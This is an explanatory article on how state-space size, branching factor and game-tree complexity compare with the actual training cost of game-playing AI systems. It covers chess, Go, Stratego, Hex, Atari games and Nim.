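# Why state-space size poorly predicts how hard a task is for learning systems

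## What do state-space size, branching factor, hidden information and episode length measure?

State-space size is the number of distinct situations that can arise in a task. In a board game, that means the number of legal positions. Computer scientists also describe a game's size by its branching factor (how many moves a player can choose from at each step), the amount of hidden information, and the length of a game. They devised these measures to work out how much computation it would take to search a game exhaustively. AI researchers and journalists have since used them to rank games by how hard they should be for a machine to learn. By this reasoning, Go should be harder than chess because it has more positions, and Stratego should be harder than Go because it has a bigger tree of possible games.

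Whether such rankings hold up is an empirical matter. It helps first to know what the numbers count, because even specialists mix them up.

### Tasks, states and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its practitioners describe a task by its states, actions, transitions and rewards. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and the actions are whatever the learner can do there. The transition rule determines which state comes next, sometimes partly by chance. The reward is a number the learner receives as feedback on how well it is doing. In most board games, the learner receives it only at the end, as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

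A state can include information that isn't visible. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, included in a chess position the placement of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, the last move played, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Each of these can change which moves are legal or when the game ends in a draw.

A policy takes a state and returns an action, or a probability for each action. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and the episode length is the number of steps in it, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the horizon. Board-game researchers count these steps in ply, where one ply is one move by one player.

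### Counting positions and counting games

In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) defined state-space complexity as the number of legal positions reachable from the start of the game, and used tic-tac-toe to show how to calculate it. Each of the nine squares is empty, a cross or a nought, which allows 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. Crosses must equal noughts or exceed them by one, which leaves 6,046. Excluding arrangements in which play continued after three in a row leaves 5,478.

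Tic-tac-toe has more complete games than positions because players can reach the same position by many orders of moves. The first player has nine squares to choose from, the second eight, and so on, which gives at most 9! = 362,880 games. The actual number is 255,168, because some games end before the board is full.

That gap can be enormous. In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) counted 57 legal positions on a 2×2 Go board and 386,356,909,593 possible games. Games can run long because captures keep emptying the board and the only limit is a rule that no position may recur. For chess, Labelle, in *The longest possible chess game*, put the number of possible games between 10^29241 and 10^34082. That total is so large because it includes games that shuffle pieces about for up to 8,848.5 moves.

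This total, the game-tree size, is useless for comparing games that people actually play. The figure that researchers usually quote is the game-tree complexity. Allis's definition runs through search. Suppose a program tries every move, every reply, and so on, down to the smallest depth that settles the result of the starting position. The game-tree complexity is the number of end points (leaves) of that tree. Nobody can compute it for chess, so Allis approximated it from tournament play. If players have on average b legal moves, and games last on average d ply, then the tree has roughly

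b × b × ... × b (d times) = b^d

leaves. For chess, Allis took b = 35 and d = 80. The base-10 logarithm of 35 is about 1.544, and 80 times that is 123.5, so 35^80 comes to about 10^123. For Go, with b = 250 and d = 150, the same steps give 2.398 × 150 = 359.7, or about 10^360.

These are loose numbers. Professional Go games average about 211 moves, not 150, and 250^211 is about 10^506. Sixty-one extra moves add 146 zeros.

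Position counts are more reliable, and the count for Go is exact. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172. An arrangement is legal only if every connected group of stones touches an empty point. Tromp and Farnebäck's method counts the legal arrangements by sweeping across the board and tracking only the information at the moving border that affects legality. The final count, which Tromp announced in January 2016, is about 2.08 × 10^170, or about 1.2% of all arrangements.

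The number of legal chess positions has only been estimated, but the current estimate is good. Shannon's rough figure of 10^43 came from counting arrangements of all 32 pieces on 64 squares, with no captures or promotions. Allis allowed for both and guessed about 10^50. Tromp's *John's Chess Playground* now gives 4.8 × 10^44, based on random sampling. Tromp's forum thread *On the number of chess positions* reports that 56,011 of a million random candidate positions were legal, which gives an estimate of (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10^44.

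The table lists both kinds of count for each game, ordered by number of positions. The averages and most of the tree figures come from Allis.

| Game | Legal positions | Moves per turn (b) | Length in ply (d) | Game-tree complexity | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine men's morris | 10^10 | 10 | 50 | 10^50 | 1993 |
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | 4 | 36 | 10^21 | 1988 |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 2.8 | 70 | 10^31 | 2007 |
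| Othello | 10^28 | 10 | 58 | 10^58 | 2023 |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | 35 | 80 | 10^123 | no |
| Go-moku (15×15) | at most 10^105 | about 210 | 30 | 10^70 | 1992 |
| Stratego | about 10^115 | – | – | 10^535 | no |
| Go (19×19) | 2.1 × 10^170 | 250 | 150 | 10^360 | no |

The two columns rank the games differently. Nine men's morris has far fewer positions than checkers but a far larger game tree. Go-moku, in which the first player to line up five stones wins, even has a tree smaller than the upper bound on its positions, because a typical game ends after 30 ply, too early to reach most of the possible arrangements of stones.

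Confusing the number of states with the size of the game tree does the most damage in Stratego, a two-player game in which each side arranges 40 pieces whose identities the opponent cannot see. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned to play Stratego at expert level. The paper's abstract gives the game tree about 10^535 nodes, but its introduction calls the same figure "possible states" and compares it with 10^360 "states" for Go. DeepMind's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), also equates the number of possible game states with game-tree complexity. A journalist who reports that Stratego has 10^535 states is therefore repeating what the developers wrote. The usual estimate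 for the number of positions in Stratego is about 10^115, which is some 55 orders of magnitude smaller than the number in Go.

### Hidden information

In a game of perfect information, such as chess or Go, every player can always see the whole current state. In poker, bridge and Stratego, part of the state is hidden from players. Game theorists describe this hidden information using information sets, which are groups of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart given everything they have seen so far. The player has to use the same policy in every position in the group, even if the best move differs between those positions.

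In two-player Texas hold'em, a player who has just been dealt two cards knows that the opponent holds two of the other 50, so the information set contains 1,225 positions, one for each possible hand. Information sets in Stratego start out much larger. Each side can arrange its 40 pieces in about 10^33 ways, so before the first move a player faces about 10^33 positions that look identical. Fights and piece movements then reduce that number. DeepMind's comparison table lists 10^66 starting configurations, which counts both players' setups together. The DeepNash paper gives 10^66 for each player, which looks like a mistake.

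Neither the position count nor b^d measures hidden information. Kriegspiel, which Shannon mentioned as a contrast to chess, is chess in which neither player can see the other's pieces. The possible board positions are essentially the same as in chess, but Kriegspiel players face a different problem and may need to randomise between moves to stay unpredictable.

### Complexity classes

Articles about hard games often call a game "PSPACE-complete" or "EXPTIME-complete". These labels come from computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. An 8×8 board has a fixed size, so theorists generalise the game to an n×n board and ask how hard it is to decide who wins from an arbitrary position.

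PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. EXPTIME is the class it can solve in time that grows at most exponentially with that size. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Roughly speaking, games that must end after a modest number of moves because the board fills up, such as generalised Othello and go-moku, tend to be PSPACE-complete. Games that can last exponentially many moves because pieces can move back and forth, such as generalised chess and checkers, tend to be EXPTIME-complete. Tromp and Farnebäck credit Lichtenstein and Sipser with proving in 1980 that Go is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in PSPACE, and Robson with proving in 1983 that it is EXPTIME-complete under the basic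 rule against immediately retaking a stone.

These theorems concern worst cases on ever larger boards, so they reveal almost nothing about the difficulty of a game on a board of fixed size. For any fixed board, there is a finite table listing the best move in each position, and looking up an entry takes constant time. In the theory, that makes the problem trivial whether the table has 5,478 rows or 10^170. The history of solved games supports this, since checkers, from the harder class, was solved 16 years before Othello, from the easier one.

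### What the counts were made for

In a 1950 paper, Shannon estimated the number of possible chess games and the number of positions, linking each to a way of playing perfectly. A machine could calculate every variation to the end of the game. With about 30 legal moves per turn, one move by each side gives about 10^3 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10^120. Shannon wrote that at one variation per microsecond, the first move would take over 10^90 years, though the arithmetic gives about 10^106. Or the machine could look up each position in a "dictionary" of 10^43 entries, which Shannon judged equally impractical.

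After ruling out perfect play, Shannon aimed for skilful play, comparable to a good human's. He used a rough formula for scoring positions that gave nine points for a queen, five for a rook and small penalties for weak pawns. The enormous numbers were an argument against exhaustive methods, but they didn't measure how hard it would be to play well.

According to Allis, state-space complexity is mainly useful for bounding which games a computer can solve by complete enumeration, and in 1994 the limit was about 10^11 positions. Game-tree complexity instead estimates the work of a forward search, though it can overstate that work. The standard method, alpha-beta search, skips the rest of a line of play once it finds a reply that rules that line out, and in the best case it examines about b^(d/2) positions instead of b^d. For chess that would still be about 10^62.

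*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solving a game. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position, and a strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

Their own weak solution of checkers illustrates the intended use of the size measures. The team worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 3.9 × 10^13 in total. A second program searched forwards from the opening until it reached positions in that database, which happened fairly quickly because checkers forces players to capture. The work began in 1989 and stalled in 1996 because the problem was still too big for the available machines. By 2001, hardware had improved enough to rebuild in a month a database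 that had originally taken seven years. The final proof needed about 10^14 calculations and showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

Allis's forecasts from position counts also did well. He expected awari, with 10^12 positions, to be the next game solved and thought checkers was a likely candidate after that; both have since been solved. He considered the prospects of solving Othello "extremely remote" unless it had some undiscovered structure. Othello remained unsolved until Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that perfect play leads to a draw.

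Go-moku's upper bound of 10^105 positions is far higher than that of chess, but Allis solved the game in 1992 with 11.9 days of processor time and search trees totalling 5.3 million nodes. A player who threatens to complete five in a row forces the opponent to respond at once, so a chain of threats leaves the defender almost no choice, and the search can ignore nearly all of the roughly 200 legal moves. Schaeffer and colleagues rated the difficulty of solving a game on two scales, the size of the space and the difficulty of choosing correct moves, and put go-moku low on the second. So even for solving games exhaustively, which the counts were designed for, size limits brute-force search, but a clever enough argument can avoid that limit.

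### From enumeration to learning

A learning system does not have to enumerate every state. A tabular learner comes closest, because it stores a separate entry for each state and carries nothing over from one to another. It is Shannon's dictionary filled in by experience, and the memory and training it needs do depend on the number of states. Most modern systems instead train a neural network, whose output for one state depends on what it has learned from others. Acting well in states never seen in training is called generalisation.

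*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion five games to none. The paper starts from the same b^d, with the same averages Allis used, and AlphaGo reduces both b and d in its search. A policy network gives a probability for each move in a position, so the program can concentrate on a few promising moves instead of 250. A value network predicts the winner from a position, so the program doesn't have to play on to the end.

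AlphaGo combines its policy and value networks in a tree search. It repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, preferring moves that have scored well so far and moves to which the policy network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. At the end of each line, it scores the new position by combining the value network's prediction with the result of a fast simulated game, then uses that score to update the scores of the moves that led there. After many repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often from the current position.

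The networks learned partly from human games and partly by self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. When Silver and colleagues trained the value network on complete human games, it largely memorised the outcomes, with an error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, and it generalised better, with an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Thirty million positions is about one in 10^163 of the legal positions in Go.

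Two quantities measure the resources such learning requires. Sample complexity is the number of interactions or examples a given learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Both depend on the learner as well as the task. For example, a tabular learner and a neural network can need very different amounts of experience to learn the same task with 10^170 positions.

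## How well do these measures rank games by what it cost to master them?

The measures rank games about right at the extremes but misplace much of the middle. Backgammon took little computation to learn and StarCraft II took a lot, as their sizes suggest. For games between them, the computation needed often depended more on the algorithm than on the game. One Go program reached top strength with about a fiftieth of the computation an earlier one needed on the same board.

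### What each game cost

Most of the figures come from the developers' own papers. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, without human games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) details what it took to train OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes attack each other's bases. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft II, a war game in which each player runs an economy and an army in real time. DeepMind announced the AlphaStar result in October 2019 in *AlphaStar*.

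Two later systems took less compute to train. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced the Go program KataGo, and *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, which plays Stratego. The FLOP figures in the table are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. A TPU is a Google chip for neural networks, and a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year.

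| Game | Formal size | First play above top humans | Training of a strong learned system | Later, cheaper system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | about 10^20 positions | 1992 (about level) | TD-Gammon: 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP | – |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 positions | 1997 (Deep Blue) | AlphaZero: 44 million games, 9 hours on about 5,000 TPUs | – |
| Shogi | about 10^71 positions | by 2017 | AlphaZero: 24 million games, 12 hours on about 5,000 TPUs | – |
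| Stratego | about 10^115 positions | 2022 (DeepNash, expert level only) | – | Ataraxos: a few thousand dollars |
| Poker (no-limit hold'em) | about 10^161 decision points with two players | 2017 (Libratus) | Libratus: 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP | Pluribus: 6.6 × 10^16 FLOP |
| Go | 2.1 × 10^170 positions | 2016 (AlphaGo) | AlphaZero: 21 million games, 34 hours on about 5,000 TPUs | KataGo: 4.2 million games, 1.4 GPU-years |
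| Dota 2 | game tree of at least 10^78,000 | 2019 (restricted rules) | OpenAI Five: 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP | Rerun: 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| StarCraft II | about 10^26 choices per step | not shown | AlphaStar: 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | – |

Nobody has counted the states of the two video games, so their sizes are rough estimates. OpenAI Five chose about 20,000 actions in a 45-minute game, each from between 8,000 and 80,000 options. Even the lower number gives a b^d of 8,000^20,000, or about 10^78,000, for a single hero.

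The level of human play used for comparison also varies. TD-Gammon played at about the level of the best humans. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of ranked players on the game's official server, which doesn't show that it would beat the best professionals. OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, but in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the 117 heroes, with a few awkward items removed.

The ranking fails even within poker. Libratus used about 8,000 times as much compute as Pluribus, which came two years later and played a formally larger game, with five opponents at once.

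It is also hard to say whether Go took more training compute than Dota 2, because the estimates for Go conflict. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's first Go program to learn without human games, above 10^23 FLOP. That would be more than OpenAI Five used for Dota 2, which has a far larger game tree. But a later table from Epoch AI, where Rahman, Owen and You all worked, gives AlphaGo Zero only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaZero 1.1 × 10^20.

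The most likely explanation is that the lower figures count only the arithmetic of updating the network and leave out the self-play games. AlphaZero used about 400 times as much arithmetic to play its games as to learn from them. It played 21 million games of Go, at roughly 211 moves per game and 800 network evaluations per move, for a total of 3.5 × 10^12 evaluations. The updates used 2.9 × 10^9 positions, each requiring about as much arithmetic as three evaluations. OpenAI Five doesn't search ahead and evaluates its network once per action, so its total depends much less on whether the games are counted. Ranking Go against Dota 2 or StarCraft II by training compute therefore depends on an accounting choice that can change the total for Go by a factor of 150 or more.

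### One algorithm, three games

AlphaZero allows a cleaner comparison, because Silver and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games. The program starts by playing randomly. Before each move, it runs a tree search like AlphaGo's, with 800 simulations. It then trains its network to predict which moves the search ranked highest and who won the game. Each training step adjusts the network using 4,096 positions from recent games.

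In shogi, AlphaZero overtook Elmo, the computer champion, after 110,000 training steps. In Go, it took 165,000 steps to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In chess, it took 300,000 steps to overtake Stockfish, a leading chess program. Chess therefore took the most training steps, although it has the fewest positions, the smallest branching factor and the smallest game tree of the three.

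Ranking the games by hours of training changes the order. Shogi took under two hours, chess four and Go eight. Each step of Go training was slower because Go games are longer and each move took 200 milliseconds of search, compared with 40 for chess. Size does have an effect, since it makes each game slower to play, but a much weaker one than the position counts suggest.

The comparison is unreliable, though, because the opponents differed in strength relative to human players. Chess programs had passed the human champion in 1997 and improved for two more decades, so Stockfish was far stronger than any human. Shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions, and the Go opponent was a year-old program that DeepMind had itself surpassed. Overtaking the reference opponent was therefore a much more demanding standard in chess, and the 300,000 steps may reflect Stockfish's strength more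 than the difficulty of chess. The paper doesn't give the number of steps needed to reach a fixed human standard in each game, which would be a better basis for comparison.

Silver and colleagues also suggest that their network suits Go better than the other two games because it applies the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board, and Go's rules are also the same everywhere and depend on neighbouring points. In chess, a pawn's options depend on the rank it stands on, and a queen can act across the whole board. If that made chess slower to learn, the cause was the fit between the game and the network's inductive bias (the kinds of pattern it learns easily), which a count of positions doesn't measure.

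AlphaZero's training also gives a sense of how little of a game a learner has to see. In its full chess run it trained on at most

700,000 steps × 4,096 positions = 2.9 × 10^9 positions.

AlphaZero trained on about 3 billion chess positions, or 6 × 10^−36 of the 4.8 × 10^44 legal ones. Counting every position that its search visited during 44 million games, at 80 ply each, raises the share about a thousandfold, to 6 × 10^−33. In Go, the same number of training positions is about 10^−161 of the legal ones. AlphaZero trained on a far smaller fraction of positions in Go than in chess, yet it overtook its Go opponent in about half as many steps.

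Surely most legal chess positions, such as boards crowded with promoted queens, would never arise in a sensible game, and AlphaZero saw a larger share of the positions that matter than of all legal positions. This is a reason against using the count of legal positions to measure difficulty, since it includes so many irrelevant ones.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, so each of the three figures measures the training it took to learn a single game from scratch.

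### Arimaa, a game designed to resist computers

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa to be easy for people to learn and hard for computers to play well, and published its rules in 2002. It uses a chess board and the same number of pieces as chess. A turn consists of up to four steps, which the player can divide among several pieces, so the average branching factor is about 17,000, nearly 500 times that of chess. A search that could reach eight turns ahead for each side in chess would reach about three in Arimaa.

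Syed also removed other aids that chess programs rely on. Each player chooses a starting arrangement from 64,864,800 possibilities, so a stored library of openings is useless. Captures are rare (3% of steps, against 19% of moves in chess), so counting pieces is of little use for judging positions. Games seldom reach an endgame with few enough pieces for a database to cover.

Omar Syed, the inventor of Arimaa, offered $10,000 to the first program to beat three top human players at the game by 2020, playing three games against each on an ordinary home computer. David Wu's program won the prize in 2015, taking seven of the nine games. It used the same basic search as a chess program, but it had learned from expert games to rank possible moves, and it skipped most of the low-ranked ones.

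Programs took 13 years to beat top human players at Arimaa. Chess took 47 years, from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, with far more people working on it and special hardware at the end. The two periods aren't strictly comparable, because Arimaa programmers inherited decades of chess techniques and much faster computers, and their human opponents were playing a young game. Still, if branching factor were what mattered, Arimaa's branching factor of 17,000 should have been a formidable obstacle. It was an obstacle only for programs that examined every move. Once a program could identify the few hundred moves worth examining, the rest required very little computation.

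### Why a program learns some Atari games faster than others

Board games supply only a few data points, but Atari games supply dozens. DeepMind trained its deep Q-network (DQN) on 49 of them using the same settings. DQN takes screen images as input and estimates how much future score each joystick action will bring. State-space size does little to distinguish these games, because the console's 128 bytes of working memory give nearly all of them the same upper limit of 2^1,024 states.

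In *What's in a Game?*, Emekligil and Alpaydın (2019) looked for features that explain why DQN learned some games faster and better than others. They trained it on 45 games, rescaled each learning curve to between 0 and 1, and grouped the curves by shape. Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, which both involve collecting items in a maze while avoiding enemies, were close together. Wizard of Wor looks much like Alien but plays differently, and it was far from Alien in the grouping. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the interpretation came after the grouping and some neighbouring games have little in common except that DQN failed at both.

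Emekligil and Alpaydın's controlled experiments are more informative. In the first set, DQN had to travel from a random starting point to a random target in a small maze. It took longer to learn larger mazes and mazes with walls. The researchers attribute both effects to the longer sequence of moves needed to reach the target.

They then added stationary enemies that ended the game on contact. One enemy slowed learning, but adding up to three more made little further difference. In the 12×12 maze, which has 100 playable squares, going from one enemy to four nevertheless multiplies the number of possible layouts by about 37,000. Once DQN had learned to recognise and avoid one enemy, it could avoid the others, so the extra states required almost no extra learning.

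In a second set of experiments, based on Pac-Man, the effect of one feature depended on the others. A small reward on the way to the goal helped DQN when there were two enemies but slowed learning when there were none, because DQN found the small reward early and then stayed near it. In a maze with a long route and a short one, adding enemies made learning faster, because they kept killing the agent on the long route and it learned to take the short one. A formula that added up points for size, enemies and rewards would get these cases wrong. The study tested one learner on simple mazes and didn't attempt such a formula, so it shows that features other than size matter but doesn't measure how much.

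### Hex: the best evidence for size

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The board can be any size, so the game is well suited to testing whether size predicts how much computation it takes to master a game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. Jones measured the networks against a separate program that plays perfectly on these boards.

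Jones measured strength in Elo points, a rating scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and set perfect play to zero. On every board the results followed the same curve. With too little compute, the best network was no better than random. Past a threshold, its rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, until it reached perfect play and levelled off. The rising part fits

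Elo = 510 × log₁₀(FLOP) − 430 × n − 4,400,

where n is the length of the board's side. Setting Elo to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play, which comes to about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP on the 3×3 board and 1.6 × 10^16 on the 9×9 board. Each step up in board size multiplies the cost by seven. (Jones also reports that the compute needed to see any improvement over random play rises fourfold per step, though the fitted parameters imply about twofold.)

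When Jones fitted the formula only to small Hex boards, it predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as more small boards went into the fit. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes work by Neumann and Gros that found a similar relation between compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

So size can predict the compute needed to master a game very well, even though compute grew far more slowly than the number of positions. Each cell of a Hex board is empty or holds one player's stone, so the number of arrangements is at most 3^9, or about 20,000, on the smallest board and 3^81, or about 4 × 10^38, on the largest. That is a rise of 34 orders of magnitude, while the compute for perfect play rose by five. Compute grew exponentially with the side of the board, and the number of positions grew exponentially with its area. Much of the extra compute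 seems to have gone into larger networks rather than more experience, because the limit Jones set on training samples rose only from 400 million to 2 billion.

Board size works as a predictor in Hex because everything else stays put. The rules, the goal, the learning method and the standard of play are all the same, and so are the patterns worth knowing. A bigger board has more cells, more moves to choose from, longer games and longer chains to plan, and all of these grow together. The side length stands in for the whole bundle. (For the same reason, Jones's results can't reveal which part of the bundle drives the cost.)

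The properties that make a game hard to learn don't always increase together between different games, such as Hex and chess or chess and Stratego. One game may have more positions but simpler patterns, or a smaller tree but hidden pieces. Different games may also have much less in common than different board sizes of the same game. Wu trained a single KataGo network to play Go on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, so it could use what it learned on one board on the others, whereas AlphaZero had to learn each game from scratch.

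### What else changes the cost

A table that compares games across decades also compares the computing budgets available at the time. TD-Gammon's 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP was a lot of computing in 1992, and nobody could then have used the 10^22 FLOP that later went into Dota 2. Researchers tackled bigger games later, with bigger computers, which would produce a correlation between size and compute even if size had no effect on difficulty. These tables also leave out failures. In 1994, NeuroChess applied TD-Gammon's style of learning to chess and won 13% of its games against a standard chess program, so it doesn't appear in any table of the compute needed to master chess.

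Developing a training method can take more compute than training a system with the finished method. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, during which OpenAI changed the network and the game's rules more than twenty times without restarting training. Berner and colleagues then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun used 150 petaFLOP/s-days, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five, and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. A petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Berner and colleagues note that they could not have started with Rerun, because the first run taught them how to build it. The compute figure for AlphaZero likewise excludes what DeepMind used to develop the programs before it.

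A game can also take a lot of computing to master simply because its simulator is slow. Each machine playing Dota 2 for OpenAI Five ran the game at about half its normal speed and produced 7.5 steps per second, so OpenAI needed a great many machines. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a superhuman player of that strategy game in seven days on four GPUs, using a simulator that runs over 40 million frames per second on one GPU.

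Human data can replace a large amount of exploration. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, and this alone put it above 84% of players. In a smaller test by Vinyals and colleagues with a fixed amount of training, the full method reached 1,540 Elo points and a version with no human data reached 149, on a scale where a player that never does anything scores zero. AlphaStar's compute is therefore the amount used to master StarCraft II after a long head start, and these experiments don't show how much it would have needed without one. AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and KataGo had no such head start, although OpenAI wrote scripts for some decisions, such as which items to buy, and rewarded its agents for intermediate achievements as well as for winning.

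The largest distortion may come from the choice of what skill level counts as mastery. In Hex, reaching a level 1,000 Elo points higher took a hundred times more compute. In Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo needed 513 GPU-days of training to beat the earlier open programs, and that its later, stronger networks took more than 15,000, or about 30 times as many.

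### The same game for a fiftieth of the cost

KataGo is the clearest evidence that the compute needed to master a game depends on how the system is trained, not just on the game. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, took about 74 GPU-years. Wu's original KataGo run surpassed it with 1.4 GPU-years, starting from random play and training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu puts AlphaZero's Go training at about 41 TPU-years, while the 34 hours on 5,000 TPUs reported in the 2017 AlphaZero paper come to about 19. KataGo used far less compute than either figure.

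To find the source of the savings, Wu removed one improvement at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength. The biggest gain, a factor of 1.65, came from giving the network more to learn from each game. AlphaZero's network learns who won, which is one bit of information after about 200 moves. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each of the 361 points. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the error shows up in that corner, so the network can correct the mistake without many more games.

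Learning which moves are good requires deep searches, while learning who is winning requires many finished games. Another change balances these needs by having KataGo search thoroughly on a quarter of its turns, record only those for training, and play the rest quickly so that the game ends sooner. This cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.37. Adding layers that summarise the whole board cut it by 1.60, and supplying a few facts specific to Go, such as which stones the opponent can trap in a certain forced sequence, cut it by 1.55. With two smaller changes included, all the factors multiply to about 9. Wu thinks this understates the combined effect, because several of the changes were still growing in importance when the tests ended, and attributes part of the remaining gap to differences in engineering.

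By Jones's measure, shrinking a Hex board from 9×9 to 7×7 would reduce the compute needed for training by a factor of 50. Wu achieved the same reduction in Go without changing the board size.

The compute needed to master a game also depends on the training method. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, dropped search from training and reached about AlphaGo's level with seven GPUs in five months, or roughly three GPU-years. A method that reduces compute in one game may not do so in another. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training chess programs on a small budget, took several ideas from KataGo but cautions that the best way to divide compute depends on the game. Go training needs to finish more of its long games, while chess training needs more carefully searched positions.

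## Why can a children's game with few positions defeat a method that mastered Go?

AlphaZero's method learned Go from self-play alone, but it does badly at Nim, a matchstick game, on boards with fewer than a million positions. The winning strategy in Nim depends on whether certain counts are odd or even. A neural network trained in the usual way to learn such a rule gets almost no useful feedback until it has found nearly all of it.

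### Nim and the nim-sum

Nim is a two-player game played with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is impartial, meaning that both players have the same moves in any position. Chess isn't, because White can't move Black's pieces.

Charles Bouton published a complete strategy for Nim in 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. A column with an odd count gets a 1 and a column with an even count gets a 0. These digits, read as a binary number, are the nim-sum (programmers call the operation XOR). For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, it works out like this:

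| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or 9. A player who faces a nim-sum of zero loses against perfect play. From any other position, at least one move makes the nim-sum zero. Here that move has to change the eights column, and only the heap of nine has a 1 there. The other four heaps have a nim-sum of zero, so the winning move is to take all nine counters. Any reply changes a single heap and makes the nim-sum nonzero, so the first player can return it to zero.

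### What AlphaZero's method learned

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program on this board and on two larger ones, one with an added heap of 11 and the other with added heaps of 11 and 13. A heap that starts with nine counters can later hold any number from zero to nine, so the five-heap board has 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 10 = 3,840 states.

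Zhou and Riis could check the program's policy and value networks against the nim-sum. They counted the value network as correct if it gave a winning position a positive score or a losing position a negative score.

| Heaps | States | Search simulations per move | Accuracy of the value network | Share of states that are winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
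| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | near 50% | 94% |

The last column follows from the nim-sum rule. With five heaps, exactly one size of the fifth heap makes the nim-sum zero, whatever the sizes of the first four, so one state in ten is losing. A network that called every position winning would also score 90%, so that accuracy alone is weak evidence of learning. On seven heaps, the same constant answer would score 94%, but the network's accuracy was near 50%, which means the sign of its score was close to random.

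The policy network is the better guide, and it also did worse with more heaps. It clearly beat random choice on five heaps but was almost indistinguishable from it on seven.

More search did not reliably help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of 9. The policy network put 97.4% of its probability on taking eight. After 4.2 million simulations, the search had visited the winning move about nine times (0.00021% of visits). A single favourable evaluation would have made the search return to that move, so the value network presumably misjudged the resulting position too.

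On the starting board with seven heaps, the policy network rated all moves about equally, and the value network scored every outcome close to zero. Again the search ran over 4 million simulations without settling on a winning move. Two of the winning moves, taking seven from the heap of 11 and taking 11 from the heap of 13, got about 1% of the visits each. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven from the heap of nine as a third, but the nim-sum shows that the player should take three.)

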